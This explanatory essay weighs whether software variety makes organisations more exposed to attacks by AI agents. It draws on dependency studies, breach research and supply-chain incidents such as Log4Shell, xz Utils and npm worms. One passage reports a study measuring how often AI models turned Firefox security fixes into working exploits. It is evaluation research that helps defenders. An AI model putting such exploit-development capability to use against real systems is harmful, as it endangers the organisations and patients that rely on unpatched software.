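# Software variety and exposure to automated attack by AI

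## The question and the terms it needs

Software variety, which engineers also call heterogeneity or diversity, is the degree to which computers and the organisations that own them run different programs. A hospital, bank or water company depends on many programs, including operating systems, databases, web frameworks, the code inside printers and pumps, and the small components that programmers reuse to build the rest. A few of these programs run on hundreds of millions of machines. Most belong to the long tail, the many programs that each have few users.

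Long before the current generation of AI, security specialists were arguing about whether software variety protects or endangers its owners. AI agents, which are language models that use tools to plan and carry out many steps with little or no human direction, have revived the question. Agents can search software for flaws cheaply and continuously. If they make obscure programs as easy to attack as well-known ones, an organisation that relies on many obscure programs may be worse off than one that relies on a few well-maintained ones. But if the main danger is a single flaw that lets an attacker into every machine at once, variety protects the organisation.

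A small clinic might have a website where patients book appointments, a patient records system, and some old devices: an ultrasound machine, two networked printers, and a controller for the front door.

### How programmers assemble software

Few people write a program from scratch. The developer of the clinic's website probably wrote a few thousand lines and took everything else from packages, which are units of reusable code with a name and a version number. Public services called registries host these packages. *What Is Under the Hood?* (Tamanna and Uddin, 2026), a study of software for the construction industry, lists npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python and Maven for Java among the main registries. A dependency is a component that a program needs and that others wrote. Most dependencies have dependencies of their own, which are called transitive dependencies. The website's developer did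 not choose these and may not know that they exist.

A project can use many more packages than it declares. One Java project in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) declares eight packages and ends up with 127. Arafat studied 50 popular projects from each of ten registries and found that averages ranged from about 80 packages per project in Maven and npm to about one in CocoaPods, which serves Apple devices, where the operating system already supplies most of what a program needs. Finished commercial products are larger, averaging well over a thousand components in an audit by the software security company Black Duck, according to Help Net Security's *Open-source security debt grows across commercial software* (2026).

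One component can also be part of many products. Tamanna and Uddin cite an advisory in which the design-software company Autodesk listed 20 vulnerabilities in a single component that it ships with AutoCAD, Revit, Civil 3D and others.

The clinic trusts its web developer, who trusts the writers of the packages, who trust the writers of other packages. A supply chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they trust. The attacker may publish a malicious package under a plausible name, or take over a legitimate one and send out a malicious update.

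### From a flaw to an exploit

Every large program contains mistakes, and most are just a nuisance. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make software do what it should not. For example, a clinic's records system that prints dates in the wrong format has an ordinary bug, but one that fails to check who is asking for a patient's file has a vulnerability.

The flaw does no harm until an attacker can reach it. The attack surface of a system is the set of points where an attacker can send data to it or receive data from it. NIST, the US standards institute, places these points on the system's boundary in its glossary entry *attack surface*. At the clinic they include the booking form, the login page for patients and the network connection of the ultrasound machine. A vulnerable component of the website may be out of reach because the website never calls the faulty part, so a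 list of flawed components can include some that an attacker cannot reach.

The attacker then needs an exploit, a working method or program that makes use of the vulnerability. Developing one can take much more work than learning of the flaw. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested the two stages separately at the AI company Anthropic. They gave models 18 security fixes from the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. The models first had to make the unfixed program crash on demand, which proves that the attacker has found the flaw and understands what triggers it. They then had to turn the crash into control of the program. The strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, crashed the program for 14 of the 18 fixes and produced a working exploit for 8. Even with an exploit, a real attacker must still find targets, deliver the exploit and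 avoid detection.

A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the people who maintain the software. An N-day is one that has been disclosed or patched but remains open on systems not yet updated. Once a flaw is public, it usually receives a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. According to OpenSSF's *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)*, partner organisations around the world assign these entries, one for each vulnerability, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. A zero-day known only to an attacker has no entry.

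### How a fix reaches the clinic

Suppose the clinic keeps its records in OpenEMR, an open-source system (anyone may read and reuse its code) that more than 100,000 medical providers use. In mid-December 2025 the security company AISLE began inspecting that code with an AI analyser, and in the first quarter of 2026 it found 38 vulnerabilities that received CVEs. SecurityWeek's *38 Vulnerabilities Found in OpenEMR Medical Software* lists 39 issues, one of which has no CVE. The best-known earlier audit, by a human team in 2018, disclosed 23 vulnerabilities.

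AISLE reported its first findings in mid-January. Most of the fixes shipped in OpenEMR 8.0.0 on 11 February, about four weeks later, and the rest followed in three releases during March. That was quick, but until someone installs the updates on the clinic's own server, every one of those flaws remains there as a publicly known N-day.

The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and being installed on a given system. It matters because an attacker can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. The gap can open before the official release. In the Firefox cases that Xiao and colleagues studied, a median of 19 days passed between a fix appearing in the public code and the release that carried it to users.

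A fix takes a longer route to the ultrasound machine. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, Google's team for finding zero-days, describes an "upstream patch gap", in which a component's supplier has a fix but the makers of products containing that component have not yet adopted the fix. The company that makes the machine's chip may fix its driver, but the machine's manufacturer must then adopt the fix, test it and issue an update, and a technician must visit the clinic to install it. If the manufacturer has gone out of business, the fix does not reach the machine.

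Patching is one part of hardening, which means finding and removing flaws, or changing software so that flaws are harder to use.

### Three meanings of heterogeneity

Writers on software security use "diversity" to mean several things. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (Baudry and Monperrus, 2014) surveys work ranging from commissioning several versions of one program, through automatic randomisation, to natural diversity, which nobody planned. The clinic's diversity is unplanned, and even unplanned diversity can mean three different conditions.

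Variety between systems means different organisations running different software for the same purpose. For example, one clinic might use OpenEMR, another a commercial product, and a third a program that a local firm wrote for it. An exploit for one will usually fail against the others, unless they share a component. The opposite is a monoculture, a population of systems that run the same software and so share its flaws.

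Variety within a system means that one organisation relies on many different components at once. For the clinic, this covers everything it uses itself, including the website and its packages, the records system, the printers, the ultrasound machine and the door, regardless of what its neighbours use. An attacker may need only one of these components to get into the clinic.

Software variety within organizations can be high even when there is none between them, though the two are easy to confuse. If a regional supplier sells the same bundle of forty products to every clinic in the county, each clinic runs many different products, but there is no variety from one clinic to the next.

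Version spread means that copies of the same software run at different versions and patch levels. The clinic's two printers are the same model, but one has this year's firmware and the other has its original firmware. Version spread adds no new program, but old copies keep flaws that later versions no longer have. Version spread is very common. In an audit of 947 commercial codebases, Black Duck (2026) found that only 7% of the components in use were the latest version and 92% of the codebases contained components at least four years out of date.

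In a correlated failure, many systems fail together because they share a cause. Bohme and Kataria (2006), in *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*, distinguish correlation within a firm from correlation across firms, because an insurer that covers a thousand clinics can withstand one clinic losing all its machines but not all thousand losing theirs on the same day.

### The argument under test

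The case that variety has become dangerous has five premises.

1. More distinct components mean more distinct flaws. Ten copies of one program, all at the same version, share one set of mistakes. Ten different programs bring ten sets, though the sets may overlap where the programs share code.

2. Rarely used components get less examination. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026), observes that experts will learn the internals of something as dull as font-rendering code because it helps them break into web browsers, which are valuable and prestigious targets. Much unglamorous software has "never even seen a fuzzer", a standard tool that feeds a program malformed input until it breaks.

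3. Scarce expert labour kept attackers away from those components. When the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee in 1998 that its members could take down the internet in half an hour, Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) recalls, doing such damage took real skill. People with that skill could choose their targets. A ransom from a regional hospital was worth having, but in Ptacek's account a reliable way into the Chrome browser was worth far more, so the best people did not bother with hospitals.

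4. AI agents remove that scarcity. Ptacek expects attackers to stop choosing and "just aim at everything", routers and printers included. Attacks on programs with few users start to pay once the cost of preparing them collapses, as Vauda, in *Failure got cheap*, summarises an economic model by Carlini and colleagues.

5. Repair does not spread as far as attack. To patch some of the devices in a hospital, Ptacek points out, somebody has to drive there and press a button. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026) adds that many systems cannot take patches at all and that many others never get them.

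Therefore varied infrastructure is disproportionately exposed.

The argument depends on its claim that repair is slow. Defenders have agents too, and if every flaw agents found were promptly fixed on every device, easier searching would make the clinic safer. The premises also concern different kinds of variety. The count of distinct flaws is about variety within a system, the neglect of rare programs is about the long tail, and slow repair produces version spread. Someone could accept all the premises for the clinic's old devices but not for software that a firm writes for its own use. Bruce Schneier comes close to this position in CSO's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026), where he worries about old software with no security team behind it but counts the diversity of custom-made code as an advantage to the defender.

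The opposing argument is that uniform software is the greater danger, because one flaw affects everyone who runs it. *Steps towards an Ecology for the Internet* (2025) applies this argument to the internet, where a few programs dominate most connected machines and the whole population shares their weaknesses.

### What "disproportionately" could mean

The conclusion might mean that varied infrastructure suffers more successful attacks, has more victims, or loses more in total. It can be worse by one of these measures and better by another, as some invented figures show.

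A hypothetical region has 100 clinics. In one scenario, they all run the same records program, which has a one-in-five chance each year of being compromised by an exploit that works on every copy. In the other, each clinic runs a different program, and each program has a two-in-five chance because few people have examined it. An attack is one exploit used against every clinic it works on. A clinic that closes while others stay open loses one unit, since its neighbours can take its patients. If all 100 close together, each loses three units.

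| Average per year | 100 different programs | One shared program |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 40 | 0.2 |
| Clinics hit | 40 | 20 |
| Total loss, in units | 40 | 60 |

On these figures, variety leads to two hundred times as many successful attacks and twice as many victims as the shared program, but the region loses a third less. Which arrangement loses less depends on how much worse it is for all the clinics to close at once. If each clinic lost one and a half units in a simultaneous closure instead of three, the region would lose 30 units a year with the shared program, which would then do better on every row.

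## Measuring exposure: attack surfaces and dependencies

The example of the hundred clinics used invented probabilities, and real ones are hard to find. The case against variety starts from the premise that more distinct components mean more distinct flaws. Testing that premise requires deciding what to count, working out which flaws an attacker can reach, and finding out whether organisations with more components suffer more break-ins.

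### Scoring the ways into a program

*Attack Surface Definitions* (Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues, 2018) credits Michael Howard with introducing the phrase "attack surface" to software security in 2003. Howard listed the features of a system that attackers tend to use, such as open network sockets and running services. By a simple count of these features, a machine with 50 running services is more exposed than one with 30. But a service that anyone on the internet can contact, and that has full control of the machine, is a much better target than one that only a logged-in administrator can use.

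Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing, in *An Attack Surface Metric* (2011), proposed a measure that accounts for this difference. They start with a program's methods, or routines. A method is an entry point if data from outside can come in through it, and an exit point if data can go out through it. A method that never handles outside data adds nothing to the score, even if it is badly written. Attackers reach entry and exit points over channels, such as network connections. They can also leave data where the program will later read it, such as in files, cookies or database records, so the measure includes these data items too.

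Each method, channel and data item then gets a ratio:

damage potential ÷ attacker effort

A method's damage potential depends on the privileges it runs with, a channel's on what its protocol lets an attacker send, and a data item's on its type of data. For all three, effort depends on the access rights needed to use them. The person measuring has to turn these rankings into numbers. Suppose full control of the machine scores 5 and an ordinary user's privileges score 3, while access open to anyone scores 1 and access for logged-in staff scores 3. Dividing damage potential by effort, a login routine that runs with full control and can be called by anyone scores 5 ÷ 1 = 5. A report-printing routine that runs as an ordinary user and can be called only by staff scores 3 ÷ 3 = 1.

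The attack surface is the result of three separate sums:

(sum over methods, sum over channels, sum over data items)

Manadhata and Wing do not add their scores for methods, channels and data items together, so one program can be better on one score and worse on another. This happened when they and two colleagues compared two file-transfer programs, ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD. ProFTPD was better for methods, at about 313 against 392, but slightly worse for data items, at about 19 against 18. The two tied at 1 for channels. An administrator choosing between them would have to decide whether methods or data items mattered more.

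Manadhata and Wing checked the metric in three ways. They surveyed system administrators, most of whom agreed that methods, channels and data were the right things to measure. Using Microsoft's security bulletins, they found that privileges and access rights largely correlated with the severity of a flaw. They also found that most of the vulnerability fixes they examined in Firefox and ProFTPD reduced the measured attack surface. These are reasonable checks that the metric tracks something attackers care about, but they don't test whether organisations with larger attack surfaces have more break-ins.

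The metric also has little to do with variety. If the clinic added up the scores of all its programs, the total would grow with the amount of exposed software, but two identical file servers would contribute as much as two different ones with the same score.

Theisen and colleagues reviewed 644 works that use the phrase "attack surface" and found that 71% neither defined it nor cited a definition. The rest included 48 different definitions, and those that other authors had cited fell into six groups. Some definitions count features, as Howard's did. Some count only the vulnerabilities that an attacker can reach, so a program with no vulnerabilities has no attack surface. Others use the phrase for defences such as firewalls. A claim that a new component "increases the attack surface" may be true under one definition and false under another. This section keeps NIST's definition, which concerns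 points of contact, not flaws.

### Mapping dependencies

An attack surface score describes a program's interfaces but not how many outside developers wrote the code behind them. Researchers map the program's dependencies to find that out.

*Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known map of software dependencies. It uses the public records of npm, the JavaScript registry, up to April 2018 to build a network of 676,539 packages joined by about 4.5 million direct dependencies. The network shows how many other packages a user implicitly trusts when installing a given package. It also shows each package's reach, which is the number of packages that depend on it, directly or through others.

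Each of these numbers corresponds to one side of the argument about variety. The number of trusted packages measures variety within a system, and reach measures how many projects could fail together.

The average package declared 1.3 dependencies in 2011 and 2.8 in 2018. By 2018 it had about 80 in total, including indirect ones, so a small rise in declared dependencies had led to a large rise in the total. Each of the five packages with the greatest reach affected between 134,774 and 166,086 others, or roughly a fifth to a quarter of the registry. An attacker who took over the accounts of 20 well-chosen maintainers could have reached more than half of all packages.

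Zimmermann and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.495 between the number of packages that a package trusts and the number of known vulnerabilities affecting it. This is the most direct support for the first premise, but it is weaker than it looks. The correlation accounts for only about a quarter of the variation, and it is partly built into the method. A package counts as affected when one of its dependencies has a flaw, so adding a dependency can raise the vulnerability count but never lower it.

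In *Original Sin of npm*, a newer study of the same registry, Robinson, Ikram and colleagues (2026) took a random sample of 1.5 million package names and kept the 1,077,946 that were still available and usable. They worked out each package's dependencies, then checked the names and versions against databases of known vulnerabilities. About 61% of the packages had at least one dependency, and 21.6% had at least one known vulnerability among their dependencies. Zimmermann and colleagues had put the share of packages relying on vulnerable code at up to 40%, but the two teams used different methods, so the lower figure does not show that npm has become safer.

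The sample contained 1,515 distinct vulnerabilities, and just 23 of them accounted for half of the roughly 2.15 million instances. An instance is one vulnerability in one package's dependencies. The most common vulnerability, in a tool called PostCSS that processes style sheets, affected 24,882 packages.

The software in npm is less varied than it looks, because thousands of projects with different names and authors contain the same code and therefore have the same flaws.

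However, fixing the few most common flaws would still leave most of these projects with other known vulnerabilities. Robinson and colleagues calculated that removing the top 20 would eliminate 47% of the instances but fully clear only 16% of the affected packages. Removing the top 200 would eliminate 93% of the instances and clear 74% of the packages.

These figures are a limited guide to the exposure of real organisations. The sample gives an abandoned hobby project the same weight as a package that banks use every day. The databases also list only the vulnerabilities that people have found and reported. If rare packages are examined less, as critics of variety assume, the counts miss more of their flaws, and the true distribution is less concentrated than the figures show.

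### Different products with the same parts

Other registries show the same heavy reuse. *PyPitfall* (2025) covers 378,573 packages in PyPI, the Python registry. Their dependency trees contain almost 48 million entries but only 57,767 different packages, so each of these appears about 830 times on average. For Java, *Structural and Connectivity Patterns in the Maven Central Software Dependency Network* (2025) maps 1.3 million nodes joined by 20.9 million links.

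The number of projects a flaw affects depends partly on the registry. Arafat found that a vulnerable package in Maven can affect over 24 times more projects than depend on it directly. More than a quarter of the Maven projects had over ten times as many packages as they declared, while no project did in five of the ten registries, including those for Python and Rust. In npm, the problem was mostly limited to a few extreme cases, the largest of which had 785 packages. An organisation that builds its software in Rust may therefore have much less undeclared code than one that builds the same thing in Java.

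Most programs need to compress files, encrypt connections, read dates and keep logs, and their developers tend to pick the same popular packages for these jobs. Very different products from separate companies can therefore contain the same compression code. Log4Shell, a 2021 vulnerability in a Java logging component, affected a great many products that had little else in common.

An organisation that buys a second product for variety gains less of it if the two products share components. Suppose a clinic's records system and a rival system each have 100 components. If 60 are the same, the two products have 140 distinct components between them, and a flaw in any of the shared 60 may affect both. Counting brands reveals little about this overlap, so the buyer needs a list of the components in each product.

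A software bill of materials, or SBOM, lists the components of a piece of software. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2025) examined 2,414 open-source projects in four programming languages and found that tools can produce accurate and consistent SBOMs from lock files, which record every package and the exact version installed. The file in which programmers declare their dependencies is less reliable because it often gives only a range of acceptable versions and leaves out transitive dependencies.

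### The arithmetic of many components

Suppose that each component has a probability p of containing a vulnerability, and that the components are independent, so a flaw in one makes a flaw in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that a particular component is sound is 1 − p. The chance that all n components are sound is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. So the chance that at least one has a vulnerability is

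1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance rises quickly:

| Components | Chance of at least one vulnerability | Average number of vulnerable components |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 80 | 55% | 0.8 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 10 |

An average npm project has about 80 components. Even if each one is very probably safe, the chance that at least one is not is a serious concern.

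The table also shows that, for large products, the average number of vulnerabilities is a better guide than the chance of having at least one. An organisation that cut its components from 1,000 to 500 would still almost certainly have a vulnerability. But it would have half as many on average, so it would have fewer to fix and an attacker would have fewer to find.

The formula is also sensitive to what someone calls a component. Zimmermann and colleagues describe npm's many "micropackages", which have only a few lines of code each. If a programmer splits one package with a 1% chance of a flaw into ten, each with a 0.1% chance, the combined chance is still about 1%. Counting ten components and giving each of them the original 1% would make it 10%, though nobody has added any code. (The split may bring in new maintainers, each with an account that an attacker could steal, but that is a different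 risk.)

The assumption of independence causes more trouble. Suppose the clinic uses ten products, each with a 10% chance of being vulnerable. In the first case, the products have nothing in common. In the second, they all contain the same library, which has a 5% chance of a flaw, and the rest of each product's 10% risk comes from its own code. In the third, all of the risk comes from the shared library.

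| | Nothing shared | Half the risk shared | All the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of vulnerable products | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one is vulnerable | 65% | 45% | 10% |
| Chance that all ten are vulnerable | 1 in 10 billion | 5% | 10% |

The simple formula gives a 65% chance that an attacker who needs only one way in will find it, regardless of what the products share. When products have components in common, the true chance is lower, but the chance of all of them failing at once rises from negligible to one in ten. Because real products do share components, the formula tends to overstate the danger of variety within an organisation and to make a correlated failure look almost impossible.

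### Flaws that an attacker cannot use

The other problem with the formula is that p usually stands for the chance that a component has a flaw, when what matters is the chance that it has a flaw an attacker can use. The PostCSS vulnerability, for example, matters mainly to programs that use PostCSS to process style sheets from untrusted sources. A programmer who runs it only on their own website's style sheets has the flawed code but gives an attacker no way to send it anything.

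Scanners compare an SBOM with a vulnerability database and raise an alert whenever a version matches. Zhou and colleagues checked a set of these alerts by hand and found that 92% were false alarms, mostly because the program could not reach the vulnerable code. They then tested whether the program used the faulty functions, which removed 61.9% of the false alarms. For every 100 alerts, the test would leave about 35 false alarms and 8 real alerts, assuming that it discards no real ones.

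If only 8% of vulnerabilities are usable, the formula gives a project with 80 components a chance of about 6% instead of 55%. A product would need about 1,000 components to get back to 55%. The 8% comes from one hand-checked set of open-source projects and may not hold for other software, but any estimate that treats every listed flaw as usable will be far too high.

A more precise tool, VulTracer, follows function calls across packages. *SCARVA* (2026) cites a result in which VulTracer removed 94% of the false alarms from npm's own checking tool. Even a reachable flaw may be useless to an attacker. In an example from *SCARVA*, the database program MongoDB includes vulnerable compression code that its other code can reach, but the default settings never select that kind of compression. The flaw would look dangerous to someone who read only the map of function calls, but it becomes dangerous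 only if an administrator changes the setting.

Tools can also make the opposite error and report that a function is unreachable when the program can call it. This is worse for the defender than a false alarm, because a false alarm only wastes time, while this error gives the developer a reason to stop looking. In Python, a program can pass functions around as data, so a tool that only reads the code can miss a call that happens when the program runs. *When Static Reachability Says No* (2026) describes a way to catch such errors by running the program, recording which functions it uses, and checking whether the tool had reported any of them as unreachable. The method catches only some of the errors, because no test run exercises everything a program can do.

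Reachability also gives no protection against malicious packages, because the attacker does not need the application to call a particular function. When Zimmermann and colleagues studied npm, a package could run a script during installation with all of the user's permissions. JavaScript also had no barrier between packages, so each one could do anything the whole application could do. Most of the 80 packages in an average project may therefore not matter for accidental flaws, but all of them matter for a supply chain attack.

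The calculation should also include the attacker's effort, which AI agents can reduce. Take a product with 1,000 components, each with a 1% chance of a usable flaw. If attackers have so little time that they find only one in a hundred of these flaws, the chance that they find at least one in this product is about 10%. If searching takes so little effort that they find half, the chance is over 99%, even though the product is the same. These numbers are again invented, but the chance rises with the share of flaws found, whatever the exact numbers are.

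### Do varied organisations suffer more breaches?

The studies of dependencies count flaws but don't record whether anyone was hacked. Other researchers start with records of real breaches and rough descriptions of the software each firm runs.

Firm size is the main difficulty for studies that compare software variety with breaches. A large firm has more kinds of software than a small one, but it also has more computers, more staff who might open a malicious email, and more money to steal. Gallagher Re's *Scanning the Horizon* (2024), a report from a reinsurance broker, notes that revenue was the best single predictor of cyber-insurance claims, and that many other risk factors rise and fall with revenue. How quickly a firm patched its software also mattered. If a study finds only that firms with more varied software have more breaches, their size might explain the result.

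A firm that buys another inherits its software, so mergers offer some evidence on how software variety affects exposure. *How Mergers and Acquisitions Increase Data Breaches* (Liang, Srinivas and Xue, 2025) followed 5,072 US public companies from 2004 to 2021. Companies that made more acquisitions had more breaches, and the effect was stronger when the buyer and the acquired firm were dissimilar. This fits the idea that unfamiliar combinations of software are hard to defend. But a merger also brings new staff, confused responsibilities and months of disruption, and dissimilar firms differ in much more than their software.

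Mohsin, Farokhnia Hamedani and Iyer (2025), in *Data Breach Risk of IT Heterogeneity and IT Centrality in Multi-Branch Corporations*, measured variety more directly. In a matched sample of 456 US corporations, those with more diverse applications were more likely to have a breach, and the link was stronger in firms with more physical equipment. They measured diversity and the amount of equipment separately, so the result is not just an effect of having more machines. It could still be an effect of having more software, because firms with more kinds of application usually have more applications.

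Variety in hardware may affect exposure differently from variety in software. Using data on firms from 2020 to 2022, Zarfsazi and Parekh (2026) found in *When Complexity Becomes Exposure* that complex software and large amounts of hardware were both associated with more breaches, while varied hardware was associated with fewer. They attribute the lower number of breaches to firms with mixed hardware avoiding the failures of a monoculture. But the link between complex software and breaches was stronger in firms with varied hardware, so a firm with complex software might gain little from mixing its machines.

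*The Role of Enterprise Systems Sourcing on Cybersecurity Breaches* (Chu and Cavusoglu, 2025) is the most careful attempt to separate variety from size. It covers 1,783 US public firms between 2007 and 2017, which had 1,019 breaches among them. For four kinds of business software (accounting, human resources, customer management and supply chain management), it measures how far each firm's sites relied on the same vendors. A firm scores 0, the maximum, if all its sites use the same vendor for a given kind of software. If half the staff work at sites with one vendor and half at sites with another, the score is about −0.69, and it falls further as the number of vendors grows.

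Chu and Cavusoglu found that firms that relied on fewer vendors had fewer breaches, after adjusting for total assets, IT spending, security products, industry and year. They also adjusted for how widely each firm used the four kinds of software. This helps separate the number of vendors from the amount of software, which their score mixes. If only half of a firm's staff work at sites with accounting software, and all of that software comes from one vendor, the formula gives about −0.35 instead of 0.

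This is fairly good evidence that large firms buying standard business software have fewer breaches when they use fewer vendors, but it does not prove that using fewer vendors is the cause. A well-run firm may both cut its number of vendors and take security seriously, and adjusting for industry and year does not remove lasting differences between firms. The number of vendors is also a poor proxy for the number of components, since one vendor's product may contain a thousand packages and five vendors may all use the same ones.

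Even if the link is causal, the reason may be that software from many vendors is harder to manage, rather than that it has more flaws. Chu and Cavusoglu mainly credit compatibility, because software from one vendor has common rules about who may log in and fewer patch schedules to follow. SAP, for example, publishes security fixes every month, while Oracle does so every quarter. Chu and Cavusoglu also found that firms with fewer vendors had fewer breaches caused by insiders, a category that includes mistakes by the firm itself. Easier management would predict this result, but a simple count of flaws would not, because an employee who already has access does not need a vulnerability in an obscure component. If management is the main reason, a firm with many vendors could remove much of the extra risk by managing them better, without replacing any.

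## Supply chain incidents and what they show

Studies that compare firms can show that those with more vendors have more breaches, but not how an attacker got in or why the damage stopped where it did. Supply chain incidents are easier to trace because the faulty or malicious code usually passes through a public registry or a vendor's official update. The details that matter for the argument about variety are where each incident began and how it spread.

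### A mistake in a shared component

Log4j is a free Java component that records events in a program, such as logins and errors. A vulnerability in it, soon known as Log4Shell, let an attacker take over a program by getting it to record a specially written piece of text. Details became public on 9 December 2021, about two weeks after an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba had reported the flaw privately. The flaw was accidental, so this was not a supply chain attack, but it reached its victims in the same way, inside software they trusted.

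Most programs record text that strangers send them, so attackers could reach the flaw in the logging library Log4j in many places. Google's engineers counted more than 17,000 packages in Maven Central that depended on the faulty module, most of them indirectly through other packages. Buying from different vendors gave little protection when the vendors had all used Log4j.

A shared component, Log4j, had spread the flaw, and the variety of products using it within each organisation then slowed the repair. A firm with fifty affected products needed fixes from many suppliers, some of whom did not know that they used Log4j. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts the project, also had to issue further fixes because the first was incomplete. In 2022 the US Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

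### Compromised builds and maintainers

In the SolarWinds attack, which the US government attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service, intruders broke into the system that turned the company's source code into finished software. They put malicious code into updates for Orion, a network management program, between March and June 2020. The updates had SolarWinds' genuine digital signature. The security company FireEye discovered the attack that December while investigating a break-in to its own systems.

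Up to 18,000 customers installed the malicious updates to SolarWinds' Orion software, but US officials counted only about 100 companies and nine federal agencies that the attackers went on to break into. The attackers wanted particular secrets and had reason to stay quiet. They also had to work through each network by hand. If AI agents can do that work, the number of installations becomes a better guide to the number of victims. Software variety limited exposure to the attack, since organisations that used a rival to Orion did not receive the malicious code.

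The attacker behind the 2024 xz Utils backdoor gained access by volunteering on the project. xz Utils is a set of compression tools that most versions of Linux include, and one overworked volunteer maintained it. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for more than two years, became a co-maintainer, and then hid code in two releases that opened a way into certain Linux systems through their remote login program. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor on 29 March 2024 after noticing that logins took about half a second too long. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

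Luck and variety both helped limit the damage. Most servers were protected because they ran older, stable versions of Linux that had not yet adopted the new releases of xz Utils. The backdoor also needed the login program to be linked to the compression code. Debian and Fedora had added that link, but Arch Linux had not. The case supports the premise that attackers benefit when few people examine a component. But xz Utils was very widely used as well as neglected, and an equally neglected tool with a hundred users would hardly have been worth two years of effort.

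Other attackers save time by taking over an existing maintainer's account. On 8 September 2025, an attack on two popular npm packages, chalk and debug, began with a trusted maintainer's stolen credentials, according to *Defending against supply chain attacks like Chalk/Debug and the Shai-Hulud worm* by AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. On 31 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of axios, a package that programs use to request data over the web. People could install them for just under three hours, according to the United Nations University's *When Trust Becomes a Weapon*.

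AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* concludes that a single group, which many researchers call Sapphire Sleet, compromised debug, chalk, axios and a little-used package called typo-crypto. The group tampered with typo-crypto in March 2025, and AWS thinks it was practising, because few people downloaded the tampered version. It then moved to very widely used packages. AWS cites figures from the security company Wiz showing that about one in ten cloud environments contained the malicious versions of debug and chalk within two hours, but this does not mean that the group stole something from each of them.

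AWS holds this view with "medium confidence", based on similarities in code, methods and the servers that controlled the malware. Microsoft (2026) also attributes the axios attack to Sapphire Sleet. The link to debug, chalk and typo-crypto was new when AWS published it and is less certain. Microsoft has also blamed the group for a June 2026 attack on Mastra, an open-source framework (Palmer, 2026, *Microsoft Attributes Mastra AI Supply Chain Attack to North Korea*).

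The victims of supply chain attacks in 2026 included large, well-funded companies. In May, an attack through TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages, gave intruders limited access to OpenAI's internal source code. Digital Watch's *OpenAI responds to TanStack supply chain cyber attack* reports that the intruders took a small amount of credential material and no customer data. As a precaution, OpenAI replaced the certificates that prove its programs are genuine, so everyone who used those programs on a Mac had to update them. The same month, GitHub confirmed a breach of its internal code after an employee installed a poisoned add-on for a code editor. SiliconANGLE's *How to combat the new threats in open-source libraries* (2026) puts the number of repositories breached at around 4,000.

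### Worms in the registry

Shai-Hulud, a worm (a program that spreads copies of itself) that appeared in npm in September 2025, stole credentials from the computers of developers who installed an infected package. If it found a credential that allowed publishing to npm, it added itself to that developer's other packages and released them. Developers and security companies noticed it within about a day, but by then it was spreading quickly, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA put the total at more than 500 infected packages.

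Differences between the packages did not slow the worm, because it did not depend on flaws in them. It needed only permission to publish, which works the same way for every npm package. A second, larger wave followed in November 2025. In September 2026, *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that code from the worm had appeared in four new npm releases. npm's malware scanning did not block the code, even though researchers had already documented it.

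The largest worm of 2026 was ChainDrop, which struck npm in early August. It began in the automated release process of keyv, a package for storing data. The number of packages affected is uncertain. The Russian report *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026) counts 2,212 malicious releases of 444 packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives a much higher count from the security company Aikido.

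*ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the worm's reach by downloads. The three most popular packages, keyv, flat-cache and file-entry-cache, accounted for nearly all of these, with about 451 million downloads a week between them, or about 1.9 billion a month. This total overstates the number of separate users. Recent versions of file-entry-cache depend on flat-cache, which depends on keyv, so one installation can count three times.

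Download counts for a package include its older, clean versions. The attackers released the first malicious version of keyv as 6.0.0, and many projects accept automatic updates only when the first number of the version stays the same. Those projects would have installed 6.0.0 only if someone chose to, so the spread of versions in use again limited the damage.

ChainDrop also searched for credentials to PyPI and several cloud services. A flaw in npm does not normally affect PyPI, but a developer who publishes to both may keep both sets of credentials on one laptop.

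### Flaws in the registries themselves

Account thieves and worms look for long-lived passwords and keys, so several registries now offer Trusted Publishing. A project registers its automated build service with the registry, which then accepts releases from that service without a permanent key. The project no longer needs a key that could be stolen, but this does not help if an attacker controls the build. ChainDrop's first release went out through Trusted Publishing, and npm treated it like any other release from keyv.

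Trusted publishing can also have flaws. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes one that the security company Bloom found and named SlugFest. npm identified a trusted project by the name of its repository on GitHub, where most open-source developers keep their code, and not by the repository's permanent number. Repository names can pass to new owners, so npm might have trusted a stranger who had taken over an old name. GitHub, which runs npm, fixed the problem on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom reported it.

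A single mistake in the registry exposed more than 1,500 little-used packages to this attack. Together they had been downloaded just over 10 million times since they first appeared, an average of fewer than 7,000 each, while keyv has 154 million downloads a week. Bloom does not claim that anyone attacked the exposed packages before the fix.

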